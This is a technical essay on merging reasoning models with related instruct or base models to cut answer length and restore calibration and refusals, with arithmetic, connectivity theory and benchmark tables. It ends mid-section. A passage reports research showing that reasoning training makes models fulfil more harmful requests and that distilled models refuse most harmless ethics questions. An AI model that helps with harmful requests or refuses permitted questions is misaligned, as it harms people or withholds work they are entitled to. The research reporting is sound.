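# Merging reasoning models with their relatives instead of adding alignment training

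## What merging is and which training stages it might replace

Model merging combines several neural networks, called parent models, into one by doing arithmetic on their weights. The parents must share an architecture so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the others. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast merging with an ensemble, which runs all the networks and pools their predictions. A merged model takes no more compute to run than one parent.

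Merging also takes no training, so it appeals to people who build reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Many of these models are trained with reinforcement learning, which makes them better at mathematics and code but can also make them long-winded, overconfident and more likely to help with harmful requests. The usual remedy is another round of training, but averaging the faulty model with a relative that lacks the fault takes much less compute to try.

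### From base model to reasoning model

A language model begins as a base model. Pretraining on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) teaches it to continue text, so if given a question, it may continue with more questions. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage for its open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining for the 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 days of post-training.

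Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. The next stage is learning from preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model on new prompts, using the reward model's scores for its answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. The result is an instruct model, which follows instructions, answers directly and refuses most harmful requests. Post-training can also weaken some of the model's abilities or make its confidence less reliable, a loss researchers call the alignment tax.

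Training a model to reason takes a further stage, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The prompts are problems whose answers a program can check, either against a known solution or by running code through tests. Training adjusts the weights to make the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely. This can take little data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a total of 3,995 problems for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

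The other route to a reasoning model is distillation, where developers fine-tune a model on the outputs of one that already reasons. The Qwen team did this for its smaller models and needed a tenth of the GPU hours that the first route would have taken.

Real pipelines are more complicated than this sequence, and post-training often continues well after the model's reasoning has improved. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made reinforcement learning for reasoning famous, as SFT, RL, SFT and RL again. The largest Qwen3 models went through SFT on long chains of thought, then RLVR, then more SFT so that they could answer with or without thinking. A final round of RL covered more than 20 kinds of task, with some of the scores coming from a reward model built from human preferences.

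Some developers already include a merge in their training pipeline. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes one example, CompassMax-V3-Thinking. The model's developers ran SFT on long chains of thought, merged the result with checkpoints from the SFT of an earlier general model, and then started reinforcement learning. The merge was an added step and did not replace any training stage.

### What reasoning training tends to spoil

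The most visible side effect is longer output. A program that checks only the final answer doesn't penalize length, and longer chains of thought often help. Qwen notes an "increased thinking length" on the model card for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and recommends allowing up to 81,920 tokens when testing the model on hard competition problems.

Calibration can suffer for a related reason. When a calibrated model is 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time. But if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a confident mistake receives the same score as a hesitant one, so the reward does not penalize overconfidence.

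The loss of refusals is harder to explain, because it can happen even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning, each with a long chain of thought. They tested the model on 300 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses. The share of requests that the model fulfilled rose from 13.33% to 25.33%. For the 3-billion-parameter version, it rose from 10% to 20.33%.

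The training improved reasoning very little. The 7B model gained about two and a half points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and lost about three on AIME 2025, which is within the noise of that test.

Zhu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations. After the fine-tuning, these classifiers could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, even though the model no longer refused the harmful ones. This is mildly encouraging for restoring refusals by adjusting weights, since the model may not need to relearn what a harmful request looks like.

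I wouldn't be a safe bet to generalise from this result, though.

The training consisted of imitating another model's reasoning, with no reinforcement learning. The pattern of lost safety with intact reasoning also did not recur in two runs at 14 billion parameters, or in small models from two other families, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider set of reasoning models with matching instruct models. On Hades, a set of prompts built to provoke harmful answers, distilled models had a safety score of 20%, compared with 80% for the instruct models. But the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces also refused 82.73% of a set of harmless questions about ethics, while the instruct models refused 0.52%. A repair therefore has to make models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and a higher refusal rate alone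 is weak evidence that the repair worked.

Each of these faults has a customary repair, and each repair is a training stage:

- Safety fine-tuning shows the reasoning model harmful requests together with good refusals. It can be small: the recipe that In, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* uses about 1,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026) the model supplies its own data. The developers tell it that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, collect the reasoning it then writes, and train on that.
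- Length-penalised reinforcement learning subtracts something from the reward as the answer grows. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, group it with fine-tuning on shorter chains of thought and object that both need extra, often substantial, training.
- Calibration training asks the model to state its confidence and penalises the gap between that confidence and the outcome. With a squared penalty, a wrong answer given at 90% confidence costs 0.81 and the same answer at 50% costs 0.25.

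A merge might replace these stages, but so might methods that leave the weights unchanged. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores the chain of thought as the model generates it and inserts "Wait, think safely" when the score drops too low. On Hades, this reduced the success rate of attacks against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model for images and text, from 69.07% to 5.65%.

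### The arithmetic of a merge

The simplest merge of two parents is interpolation, a weighted average of every weight:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_other + λ θ_reasoning

Here θ is the full list of a model's weights, and λ, the mixing ratio, is the reasoning model's share. The formula returns the reasoning model unchanged at λ = 1 and the other parent at λ = 0.

If a weight is 0.20 in the other parent and 0.28 in the reasoning model, then at λ = 0.75 the merged weight is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.05 + 0.21 = 0.26. Merging two four-billion-parameter models repeats this calculation four billion times. Merging uses no training examples or gradients, but someone still has to choose λ by testing a few values.

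A merged model usually works as a language model when both parents were trained from the same pretrained weights, because models on the straight line between the parents' weights tend to have low error (linear mode connectivity).

Many of the more elaborate merging methods work on task vectors. A task vector is a model's weights after a stretch of training minus its weights before. If reasoning training moved the weight above from 0.20 to 0.28, the task vector's entry for that weight is 0.08. Developers can shrink a task vector, prune it or add it to another model.

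### Ancestor merges and sibling merges

What a merge can repair depends on how the parents are related. In an ancestor merge, the other parent is a checkpoint that the reasoning model started from. The formula then rearranges to

θ(λ) = θ_ancestor + λ (θ_reasoning − θ_ancestor)

and the bracket is just the task vector of the later training. The example weight becomes 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.26. Three quarters of the later training stays, one quarter goes, and nothing else enters. Such a merge can bring back a habit that the ancestor had and the later training eroded. It can't supply a habit that the ancestor never had. If the ancestor is a raw base model that never learned to refuse, there is no refusal training in it to recover.

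A sibling merge combines two models that were trained separately from the same base. Suppose the weight was 0.22 in that base. The instruct model's training moved it by −0.02, to 0.20, and the reasoning model's training moved it by +0.06, to 0.28. The merge at λ = 0.75 is 0.22 + 0.25 × (−0.02) + 0.75 × 0.06, which is again 0.26, but this time it includes a quarter of the change from the instruct model's own training. That change might contribute to refusals or brevity, but also to behavior nobody wanted.

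Olmo 3 includes documented pairs of both kinds. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct model's fine-tuning starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so the finished Think and Instruct models are siblings that share some reasoning training as well as a base. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the stage was shared because it improved the Instruct model's mathematics and code without lengthening its answers. Olmo 3 also includes RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model into RLVR. An RL-Zero model and its base form an ancestor pair separated only by reinforcement learning, which makes them a very clean test case.

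It is harder to tell how the models in the Qwen3 pairs, which merging researchers often use, are related. Lan and colleagues merged Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, and also merged the 30B versions. Qwen's card for the 4B Thinking model gives the training stage only as "Pretraining & Post-training" and does not identify a starting checkpoint. FriendliAI's *Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507*, a vendor's listing, describes the Instruct model as an update of the original Qwen3-4B's non-thinking mode. The two models are siblings if both started from that original, but neither description establishes that they did.

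Lan and colleagues suggest that merging resembles picking an intermediate checkpoint on the path from a direct model to a thinking one. This fits a merge between a thinking model and its ancestor, but no such training path exists between siblings, so the resemblance would need another explanation there. What a result implies about undoing reasoning training therefore depends on which kind of merge produced it.

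### Distilled models are a separate case

Researchers also use "reasoning model" for models trained in quite different ways. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning existing open models on R1's outputs, without applying reinforcement learning to them. QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, was trained with reinforcement learning, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) contrasts its direct post-training for reasoning with the distilled families.

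A distilled model's task vector contains changes learned by imitating fixed text, while a reinforcement-trained model's contains changes that earned reward on the model's own attempts. Scaling down the task vector in a merge may therefore harm one kind of model more than the other. If a merge shortens a distilled model's answers and keeps its accuracy, that is good evidence about how merging affects imitated reasoning but only weak evidence about how it affects skills learned through reinforcement learning.

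The side effects seem to differ too. With neutral prompts, Kini and colleagues measured average toxicity of 17.72% for instruct models, 31.37% for models trained with reinforcement learning and 41.93% for models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Stereotyping rose most in the reinforcement learning group. Each group contains different models, so some of the gap may come from the models rather than the training method.

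The Qwen3 family also includes both kinds of model. The original Qwen3-4B was distilled, first from its teachers' answers and then from their token-by-token probabilities on text that Qwen3-4B had written itself. The large Qwen3 models were trained directly with reinforcement learning. A merging result for one kind may therefore not hold for the other.

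## Why the average of two related models still works

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network. The main exception is when the two networks share much of their training. Such pairs tend to be linearly mode connected, meaning that every network on the straight line between their weights has an error about as low as theirs.

The test for whether the average of two related models still works comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights but showed each copy the training images in a different order. Then they built networks at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies and measured the error of each. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two copies.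 They treated anything under 2% as no barrier.

When the copies split at the random starting weights, error along the line between their weights rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. Training a single network for a while before copying it prevented this. ResNet-20, a small classifier, needed only 3% of its training before the split for the copies to end up connected, and the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%. The ResNet-20 result was the same when each copy got a full-length training run after the split, so those copies weren't connected simply because they had less time to drift apart.

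Fine-tuned versions of a language model share all of their pretraining, which is a good reason to expect them to merge. Success isn't guaranteed, because the copies in this experiment differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the data, while an instruct model and a reasoning model differ in their data, their training objective and the kind of answer they give.

### Why unrelated networks don't average

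A network's hidden units have no natural order. Suppose one network's first hidden unit responds to digits and its second to punctuation, while another network has them in the opposite order. The networks can behave identically, but averaging their weights gives two units that each respond to a mix of both. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L equivalent orderings for a network with L hidden layers of n units each, which is about 13 trillion for two layers of ten units.

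Fine-tuning avoids the problem because both models inherit the same ordering of units from their shared checkpoint. If the parents have no shared history, their units have to be aligned first. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists shared early training and this kind of alignment as the two settings where researchers commonly see linear connectivity. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) aligns independently trained language models using rotations and other transformations of the weights.

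Very wide networks are an exception. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained image classifiers that were 16 or 32 times wider than usual, without first matching up their units. Merging lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by 2.7 points for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Even shuffling the units at random before merging did little harm. However, the signal shrank at each layer of the merged networks, so Ito and colleagues had to rescale the final outputs to reduce the loss. The tasks were small and the networks unusually wide, so I don't expect this to help much with merging two unrelated language models.

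A shared base may not always be enough for two models to merge well. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) describes interpolation between reasoning models trained from one base with different objectives. Each blend was given questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each followed directly by the correct answer. The loss was higher when the blend assigned that answer a lower probability. Between some pairs of models, the loss changed steadily from one parent to the other. When the blend moved towards a model trained with DPO, the loss rose steeply past the midpoint, from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64.

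The paper treats the rising loss as a barrier, but this is a weak counterexample because the rise may partly reflect the DPO model's longer solutions. Their median length was 5,100 characters, against 1,100 for a comparison model. A model that usually reasons at length will assign a low probability to a bare answer even if it can solve the problem.

### The first-order argument

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect merging to work when the parents are close. Let θ₀ be the checkpoint they share, and let f be one of the model's outputs, such as the score it gives to a possible next token. For a small change δ in the weights, the output changes roughly in proportion:

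f(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f · δ

Here ∇f is the gradient, which lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The merged model's change from θ₀ is (1 − λ) times the other parent's change plus λ times the reasoning model's change. Substituting that for δ gives

f(θ(λ)) ≈ (1 − λ) f(θ_other) + λ f(θ_reasoning)

So averaging the weights approximately averages the outputs, as an ensemble does.

The approximation fails when the changes are large, because weights in successive layers multiply each other. Suppose a toy network outputs the product of two weights, both starting at 1. One parent raises the first weight to 1.1 and the other raises the second to 1.1, so each outputs 1.1. The midpoint has both weights at 1.05 and outputs 1.1025, an error of 0.0025. If the parents make changes ten times larger, raising their weights to 2, each outputs 2 but the midpoint outputs 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, an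 error a hundred times larger.

The same thing happens in general. If c is the curvature of the output along the line and d is the distance between the parents, then, to second order,

average of the parents' outputs − merged model's output ≈ ½ λ(1 − λ) c d²

This gap is widest midway between the parents, at λ = ½, where it equals c d²/8. Song and Zheng give the matching bound for the loss: at the midpoint it can exceed the parents' average by at most (L/8) d², where L is an upper limit on the curvature. Nobody knows L for a real language model, so the bound can't guarantee that a particular merge will work. But a shared starting point helps because it keeps d small, which lowers the bound.

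Even where the approximation is good, it only covers one token at a time. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, and a different token early on can change the rest of the chain of thought. The argument explains why a merged model still writes coherent text, but it doesn't imply that accuracy or length will change evenly with λ, and in practice they don't.

### A proof that assumes its conclusion

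Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, offer what looks like a stronger guarantee. Their method chooses a new λ for each question, so it needs every point on the line to be usable. They present a proof that this holds for instruct and reasoning models from the same base. It has three steps:

1. Both models descend from one pretrained model.
2. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model stay in the same basin, which is a connected region of low loss. Yang and colleagues credit this to work on transfer learning by Neyshabur and colleagues.
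3. The straight line between the two models stays inside the basin, "assuming" that the basin is approximately convex.

The problem is in the proof's last step. The proof is supposed to show that the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A region can be connected without being convex, as in a horseshoe, where the line between the tips crosses empty space.

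The other steps are also less certain than they seem. Neyshabur and colleagues observed the shared basin in experiments rather than proving it, and they did so well before reasoning models of this kind existed. The claim that the models share an ancestor relies on how developers typically build them, and Qwen's model card doesn't confirm it for the main test pair.

Even if the proof worked, its conclusion would be weak. The merged model's loss would be at most the worse parent's loss plus a small tolerance, whose size the proof doesn't specify. A merged model that had lost everything the reasoning training added would still meet that bound.

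The main evidence for connectivity is that these merges work in practice. Yang and colleagues tested fixed blends at λ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for two pairs of models, and each blend beat the weaker parent on average across five mathematics benchmarks. This is good evidence for those two pairs, but a developer with a different pair still has to test the merge.

### How far apart the parents are

Lan and colleagues had doubts about connectivity before they ran their merges, because they expected the switch from answering directly to reasoning at length to need changes throughout the network. So they measured the distance between each pair of Qwen3 parents, dividing the length of the difference between the two weight vectors by the length of the instruct model's weight vector.

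| Pair | Relative distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking | 7.90% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct and Thinking | 3.78% |
| NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus | 0.55% |
| WildMarcoroni-Variant1-7B and WestSeverus-7B-DPO-v2 | 0.64% |

The last two pairs are ordinary merges that worked well in earlier research. The 4B Qwen3 parents are 12 to 14 times as far apart as the models in those pairs. The bound on the midpoint's loss grows with the square of the distance, so if the models were otherwise alike, it would be roughly 150 to 200 times looser for the 4B pair.

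Yang and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar gap. They found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between instruct and thinking models in every layer and took this as a sign of linear mode connectivity. But two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity above 0.99 whenever the distance between them is under about 14% of their length, and a distance of 7.9% corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.997. The high cosine similarity and the large distance therefore describe the same gap, and neither measures loss.

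Lan and colleagues also tested whether a small share of the weights accounted for the difference between the models. They deleted a random part of the difference and scaled up the rest to compensate. Earlier work had found fine-tuned models that still worked after losing 99% of their changes, but the Qwen3 models lost almost all ability to produce language after losing 50%. The squared differences were spread out much as they would be for random Gaussian noise, with no small group of weights dominating. These differences may come from several training stages, so they are weak evidence of whether reinforcement learning alone changes many weights or few.

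The rescaling probably explains much of why a pair of models can still work after averaging but not after this pruning. Suppose you add the pruned difference to the instruct model. Half of the weights stay at the instruct model's value, and the other half move twice as far as they should, to where λ = 2 would put them. Every weight then differs from the thinking model's value by the full size of the original difference. The pruned model ends up as far from the thinking model as the instruct model is, but in an essentially random direction.

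In an interpolated model, by contrast, every weight stays between its parents' values. These results would make sense if the region of low loss is long in the direction that joins the parents and narrow in most other directions. This is a conjecture, but another experiment by Lan and colleagues is consistent with it. They tried three makeshift merges, one of which just took the instruct model and replaced the weights that differed most between the parents with the thinking model's. All three merges produced working models and kept every weight at or between the parents' values.

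Distance alone can't explain whether a merged model works. Deleting 99% of the difference between two models' weights and rescaling the rest moves a model by about ten times the original difference. For parents 0.6% apart, that is about 6% of the weight vector's length. The 30B Qwen3 pair collapsed after a move of only 3.8%, though that model may just be more fragile.

### Four ways to combine the weights

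Linear interpolation is the baseline. In the example from the previous section, a weight was 0.22 in the base, 0.20 in the instruct model and 0.28 in the reasoning model, and the merge at λ = 0.75 came to 0.26. Each of the other common operators is meant to fix something that can go wrong with linear interpolation.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) deals with shrinkage. The midpoint between two vectors of equal length is shorter than either of them. At a right angle, it has only 71% of their length. SLERP moves along an arc instead of a straight line, which preserves the length:

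θ(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_other + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] θ_reasoning

Ω is the angle between the parents' weights. Lan and colleagues calculate it separately for each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix). If the parents' tensors are almost parallel, their code uses linear interpolation instead.

For closely related models, SLERP corrects only a very small error in the linear average. With a cosine of 0.99, the angle is about 8 degrees and the linear midpoint is only about 0.25% too short. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. At λ = 0.5, the two methods scored almost the same on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, with 61.66% for the linear merge and 61.74% for the SLERP merge.

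TIES-Merging deals with parents that pull a weight in opposite directions. It works on task vectors, so it needs the base model as well as the two parents. Lan and colleagues implement it in these steps:

1. Trim: in each tensor, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. They kept 80%.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, decide whether the merged change should be positive or negative by a vote, with weights 1 − λ and λ for the two parents.
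3. Merge: average only the changes that have the winning sign, and add the result to the base.

In the running example, the instruct model's change is −0.02 and the reasoning model's is +0.06. At λ = 0.75, TIES keeps the positive sign and discards the negative change. Only the +0.06 change is left to average, so the merged weight is 0.28, the same as the reasoning model's.

With only two parents, TIES keeps one parent's value when their changes to a weight have opposite signs, rather than blending the two, and λ only affects which value it keeps. This makes it hard to set a precise balance with TIES, and may partly explain why it did poorly on the 4B Qwen3 pair. Lan and colleagues suggest the sign conflicts or their settings as possible causes. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a TIES merge of the same pair averaged 80.9% on the five mathematics benchmarks, much closer to the instruct model's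 78.4% than to the thinking model's 88.2%.

DARE (Drop And REscale) is also meant to reduce interference, but by making the task vectors sparse. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the surviving changes by 1 − p, so the expected change stays the same. Then it combines the sparse task vectors with weights 1 − λ and λ and adds the result to the base. If p is 0.9, both parents' changes to the same parameter survive only 1% of the time, so they rarely overlap.

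This depends on most of the changes being redundant, and the pruning test showed that the Qwen3 changes aren't. Lan and colleagues merged with a drop rate of p = 0.2, which turns the reasoning model's change of 0.06 into either 0 or 0.075. Both parents' changes survive 64% of the time, and when they do, the example weight becomes 0.27. Its average over the random outcomes is 0.26, the same as for linear interpolation. At a low drop rate, DARE is close to linear interpolation with added noise, and most of the collisions remain.

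Hu and colleagues also tried DARE and TIES together. At λ = 0.5, this merge of Gemma-3-12B scored 62.02% on BBH, within half a point of the simpler methods. Lan and colleagues found no consistent winner among seven established methods either. For related models like these, choosing λ deserves more effort than choosing a merging method.

### Going past λ = 1

The merging formula also accepts values of λ above 1, which exaggerate the later training instead of diluting it. If moving along the straight line through the two models simply scaled the effects of that training, setting λ slightly above 1 might improve the model.

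Hu and colleagues added more than the full task vector to the base model of Gemma-3-12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. MATH Level 5 contains difficult competition problems.

| λ | IFEval | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| 1.1 | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| 1.2 | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| 1.5 | 58.8% | 33.9% |
| 2.0 | 10.3% | 0.6% |

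Calibration also got worse. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) rose from 0.533 to 0.672. The decline is fairly gradual at λ = 1.1 and becomes steep only at higher values, though Hu and colleagues call it a "performance cliff".

The second-order formula predicts something like this. The factor λ(1 − λ) is 0.25 at the midpoint but turns negative beyond λ = 1, reaching −0.11 at λ = 1.1, −0.75 at λ = 1.5 and −2 at λ = 2. If the loss curves upwards like a bowl, a merge between the parents does better than their average, while a model beyond them does worse than a straight-line forecast.

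However, in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported gains from extrapolating slightly past the trained model. They took 12 open models trained with DPO or RLHF and moved each one further from its SFT checkpoint, using values of λ from 1.1 to 1.5. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, all 12 improved, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points after a correction for answer length. Average scores on six ability tests also rose slightly.

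The explanation is another first-order argument. If preference training improved the model along some direction and stopped before the best point, a further step in that direction should improve it again. This suggests that undertrained models should gain more, and some did. The extra step raised the length-corrected win rate of a model trained on 20% of the preference data from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of the model trained on all of it. But a model trained on 40% of the data reached only 16.6%, so the result depends on more than the amount of training.

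Differences in which training stages were extended and how the models were tested probably account for most of the conflict with the Gemma result. Zheng and colleagues extended only the preference stage, which usually includes a penalty for moving far from the SFT checkpoint. Hu and colleagues extended the whole change from the raw base model to the finished instruct model, so an extra 10% was likely a much bigger step. A judge comparing answers can also reward polish or length, while IFEval and MATH measure whether the model got it right.

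Longer answers clearly inflated some of the gains. For the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, extrapolation raised the uncorrected win rate by 10.1 points but the length-corrected rate by only 2.4. Zheng and colleagues warn that the method can amplify a bias towards long answers as well as the intended improvement. This is a serious drawback for reasoning models, whose answers are often too long already.

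The evidence for RLVR also favours small steps. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes predicting a later checkpoint by extending the line between two earlier ones. Moderate extrapolation raised scores on AIME 2024, but going further lowered them because small errors in the estimated direction grew with the step. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports a similar drift in the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using a line fitted to the first 75 training steps to predict checkpoints up to step 500. The further the line was extended, the more it overshot the real change and the less accurate its direction became.

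## Shortening a reasoning model's answers by interpolation

Long answers were the first side effect of reasoning training that developers tried to fix by merging models. They used the same mixing ratio, λ, for every weight.

The idea appeared in January 2025 in *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The team averaged a model that wrote long chains of thought with one that wrote short ones, which amounts to λ = 0.5. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the merged model used tokens more efficiently than the long one and lost very little accuracy. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging*, call the performance of the plain average inferior. Both could be right, since a merged model can be almost as accurate as the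 long one and still do worse than better methods of shortening answers.

### Early results at four sizes

In March 2025, Han Wu and colleagues tried a range of merging methods on models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At 7B, they merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that answers briefly, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This is an ancestor merge, because DeepSeek made the second model by distilling R1 into the first.

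| 7B model | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 54.5% | – |
| Plain average | 48.6% | −34.6% |
| TIES | 54.8% | −53.0% |
| AIM-TIES | 55.0% | −55.3% |
| Sens-Merging | 56.4% | −49.8% |

The paper's headline figure, answers up to 55% shorter with no loss of accuracy, comes from AIM-TIES. This method needs data because it runs sample problems through a model to find which weights to protect. Plain averaging cut tokens by about a third and lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

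The small gains in accuracy are not convincing. All six tests count equally, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by over half a point. Without AIME, the reasoning model averages 60.8%, AIM-TIES 60.7% and Sens-Merging 60.3%. The reasoning model also had a limit of about 10,000 tokens per answer, which favors models that write less. Its answers on AIME averaged 8,675 tokens, so many of them probably hit the limit before reaching a result.

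The merged models gave shorter answers by checking their work less often or not at all. Han Wu and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait" and "double-check" as signs of checking. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the reasoning model used 11.1 of these phrases per answer and the Sens-Merging model used 2.5, although most of its answers still contained at least one. The TIES model often skipped checking on easy questions. Only 19.2% of its answers to school mathematics problems contained such a phrase, compared with 50% on AIME.

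Results at the other sizes were worse. The plain average of the 1.5B models scored 12.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.6% for the reasoning parent, and wrote longer answers than the parent on the school problems. TIES did much better at this size, scoring 64.2% on MATH500 with answers about a quarter of the length, but it solved half as many AIME problems as the reasoning parent.

At 14B parameters, the plain average kept nearly all of the accuracy, but its answers were 14.7% longer. Han Wu and colleagues shortened answers by 58.6% by lowering the coefficient of another merge to 0.3, but scores fell by 7.2 points on MATH500 and 30 points on AIME. At 32B, the plain average used only 7.1% fewer tokens.

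They suggest that merging is harder when one parent is much better than the other. The MATH500 scores don't fit this well, because the gap between the parents was 35 points at 7B, where merging worked, and 34 points at 32B, where it did little to shorten answers. The same ratio may simply have a different effect on each pair. The 14B average behaved like a full reasoning model, and the merge with a coefficient of 0.3 lost much of the reasoning, so a better compromise might lie between the two.

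The study also included one model trained with reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B. Averaging it with Qwen2.5-32B left answers on MATH500 at about 3,750 tokens, and accuracy went from 90.8% to 90.4%. Averaging QwQ with the distilled 32B model produced a merge that solved only 47.7% of the school problems, although each parent solved over 95%. Each pair was tested at a single ratio, so these results don't establish that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers impossible to shorten, but they do show that a ratio that works for a distilled model may do nothing for another kind.

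### Sweeping the ratio on Qwen3

Lan and colleagues merged the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and of Qwen3-30B-A3B at many values of λ to see how models between the two parents behave. The larger model is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They tested the merges on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (a harder mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond and a creative writing benchmark.

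Accuracy on the competitions and the number of tokens both changed slowly at low values of λ, then rose quickly between about 0.6 and 0.7. Lan and colleagues retested this interval in steps of 0.01 and repeated each experiment 20 times.

The rise came at higher values of λ on harder tests. For the 30B model, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between λ = 0.60 and 0.63. On AIME 2025 it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on HMMT 2025 a significant improvement began only around 0.69. The 4B model showed a similar trend. The fine sweep stopped at 0.70, so it covered only the start of the rise on HMMT.

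A developer who picks λ using easy problems may therefore choose a value that is too low for hard ones. At λ = 0.65, the 30B merge achieved most of its gain on both AIME tests but almost none on HMMT.

Some merges are more accurate than the Thinking model and use fewer tokens, which is a Pareto improvement. Lan and colleagues give λ = 0.8 for the 4B pair and λ = 0.7 for the 30B pair as examples. They found these points by looking through many merges, which tends to pick out lucky results, so a separate experiment needs to confirm the accuracy gains.

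Some merged models also left stray reasoning tags in their output or mixed the two parents' formats. Creative writing scores fell at certain ratios, and after reading the outputs, Lan and colleagues blamed the formatting rather than the prose. Stray tags can still be a problem in a product, because software that hides the chain of thought from users relies on those tags to find where the answer begins.

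### Three stages between the parents

A group led by Taiqiang Wu studied the same two Qwen3 pairs and published more of the numbers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and 8 to each question in IFEval and GPQA Diamond. They also recorded how often a response contained the marker that closes the thinking section. These are their results for the 4B pair:

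| λ | AIME 2025 score | AIME tokens | AIME answers with closing marker | IFEval score | IFEval tokens | GPQA score | GPQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1,174 | 41.3% | 570 |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 16,794 | 0.0% | 79.7% | 4,933 | 48.9% | 1,107 |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 12,448 | 1.4% | 70.2% | 6,492 | 61.3% | 5,634 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 11,189 | 59.6% | 68.8% | 2,932 | 64.5% | 7,548 |
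| 0.6 | 71.0% | 12,681 | 100.0% | 85.9% | 1,445 | 66.2% | 8,769 |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 17,574 | 99.9% | 86.9% | 1,556 | 66.2% | 8,427 |
| 1 (Thinking) | 80.4% | 22,813 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 2,091 | 65.8% | 9,114 |

Taiqiang Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages.

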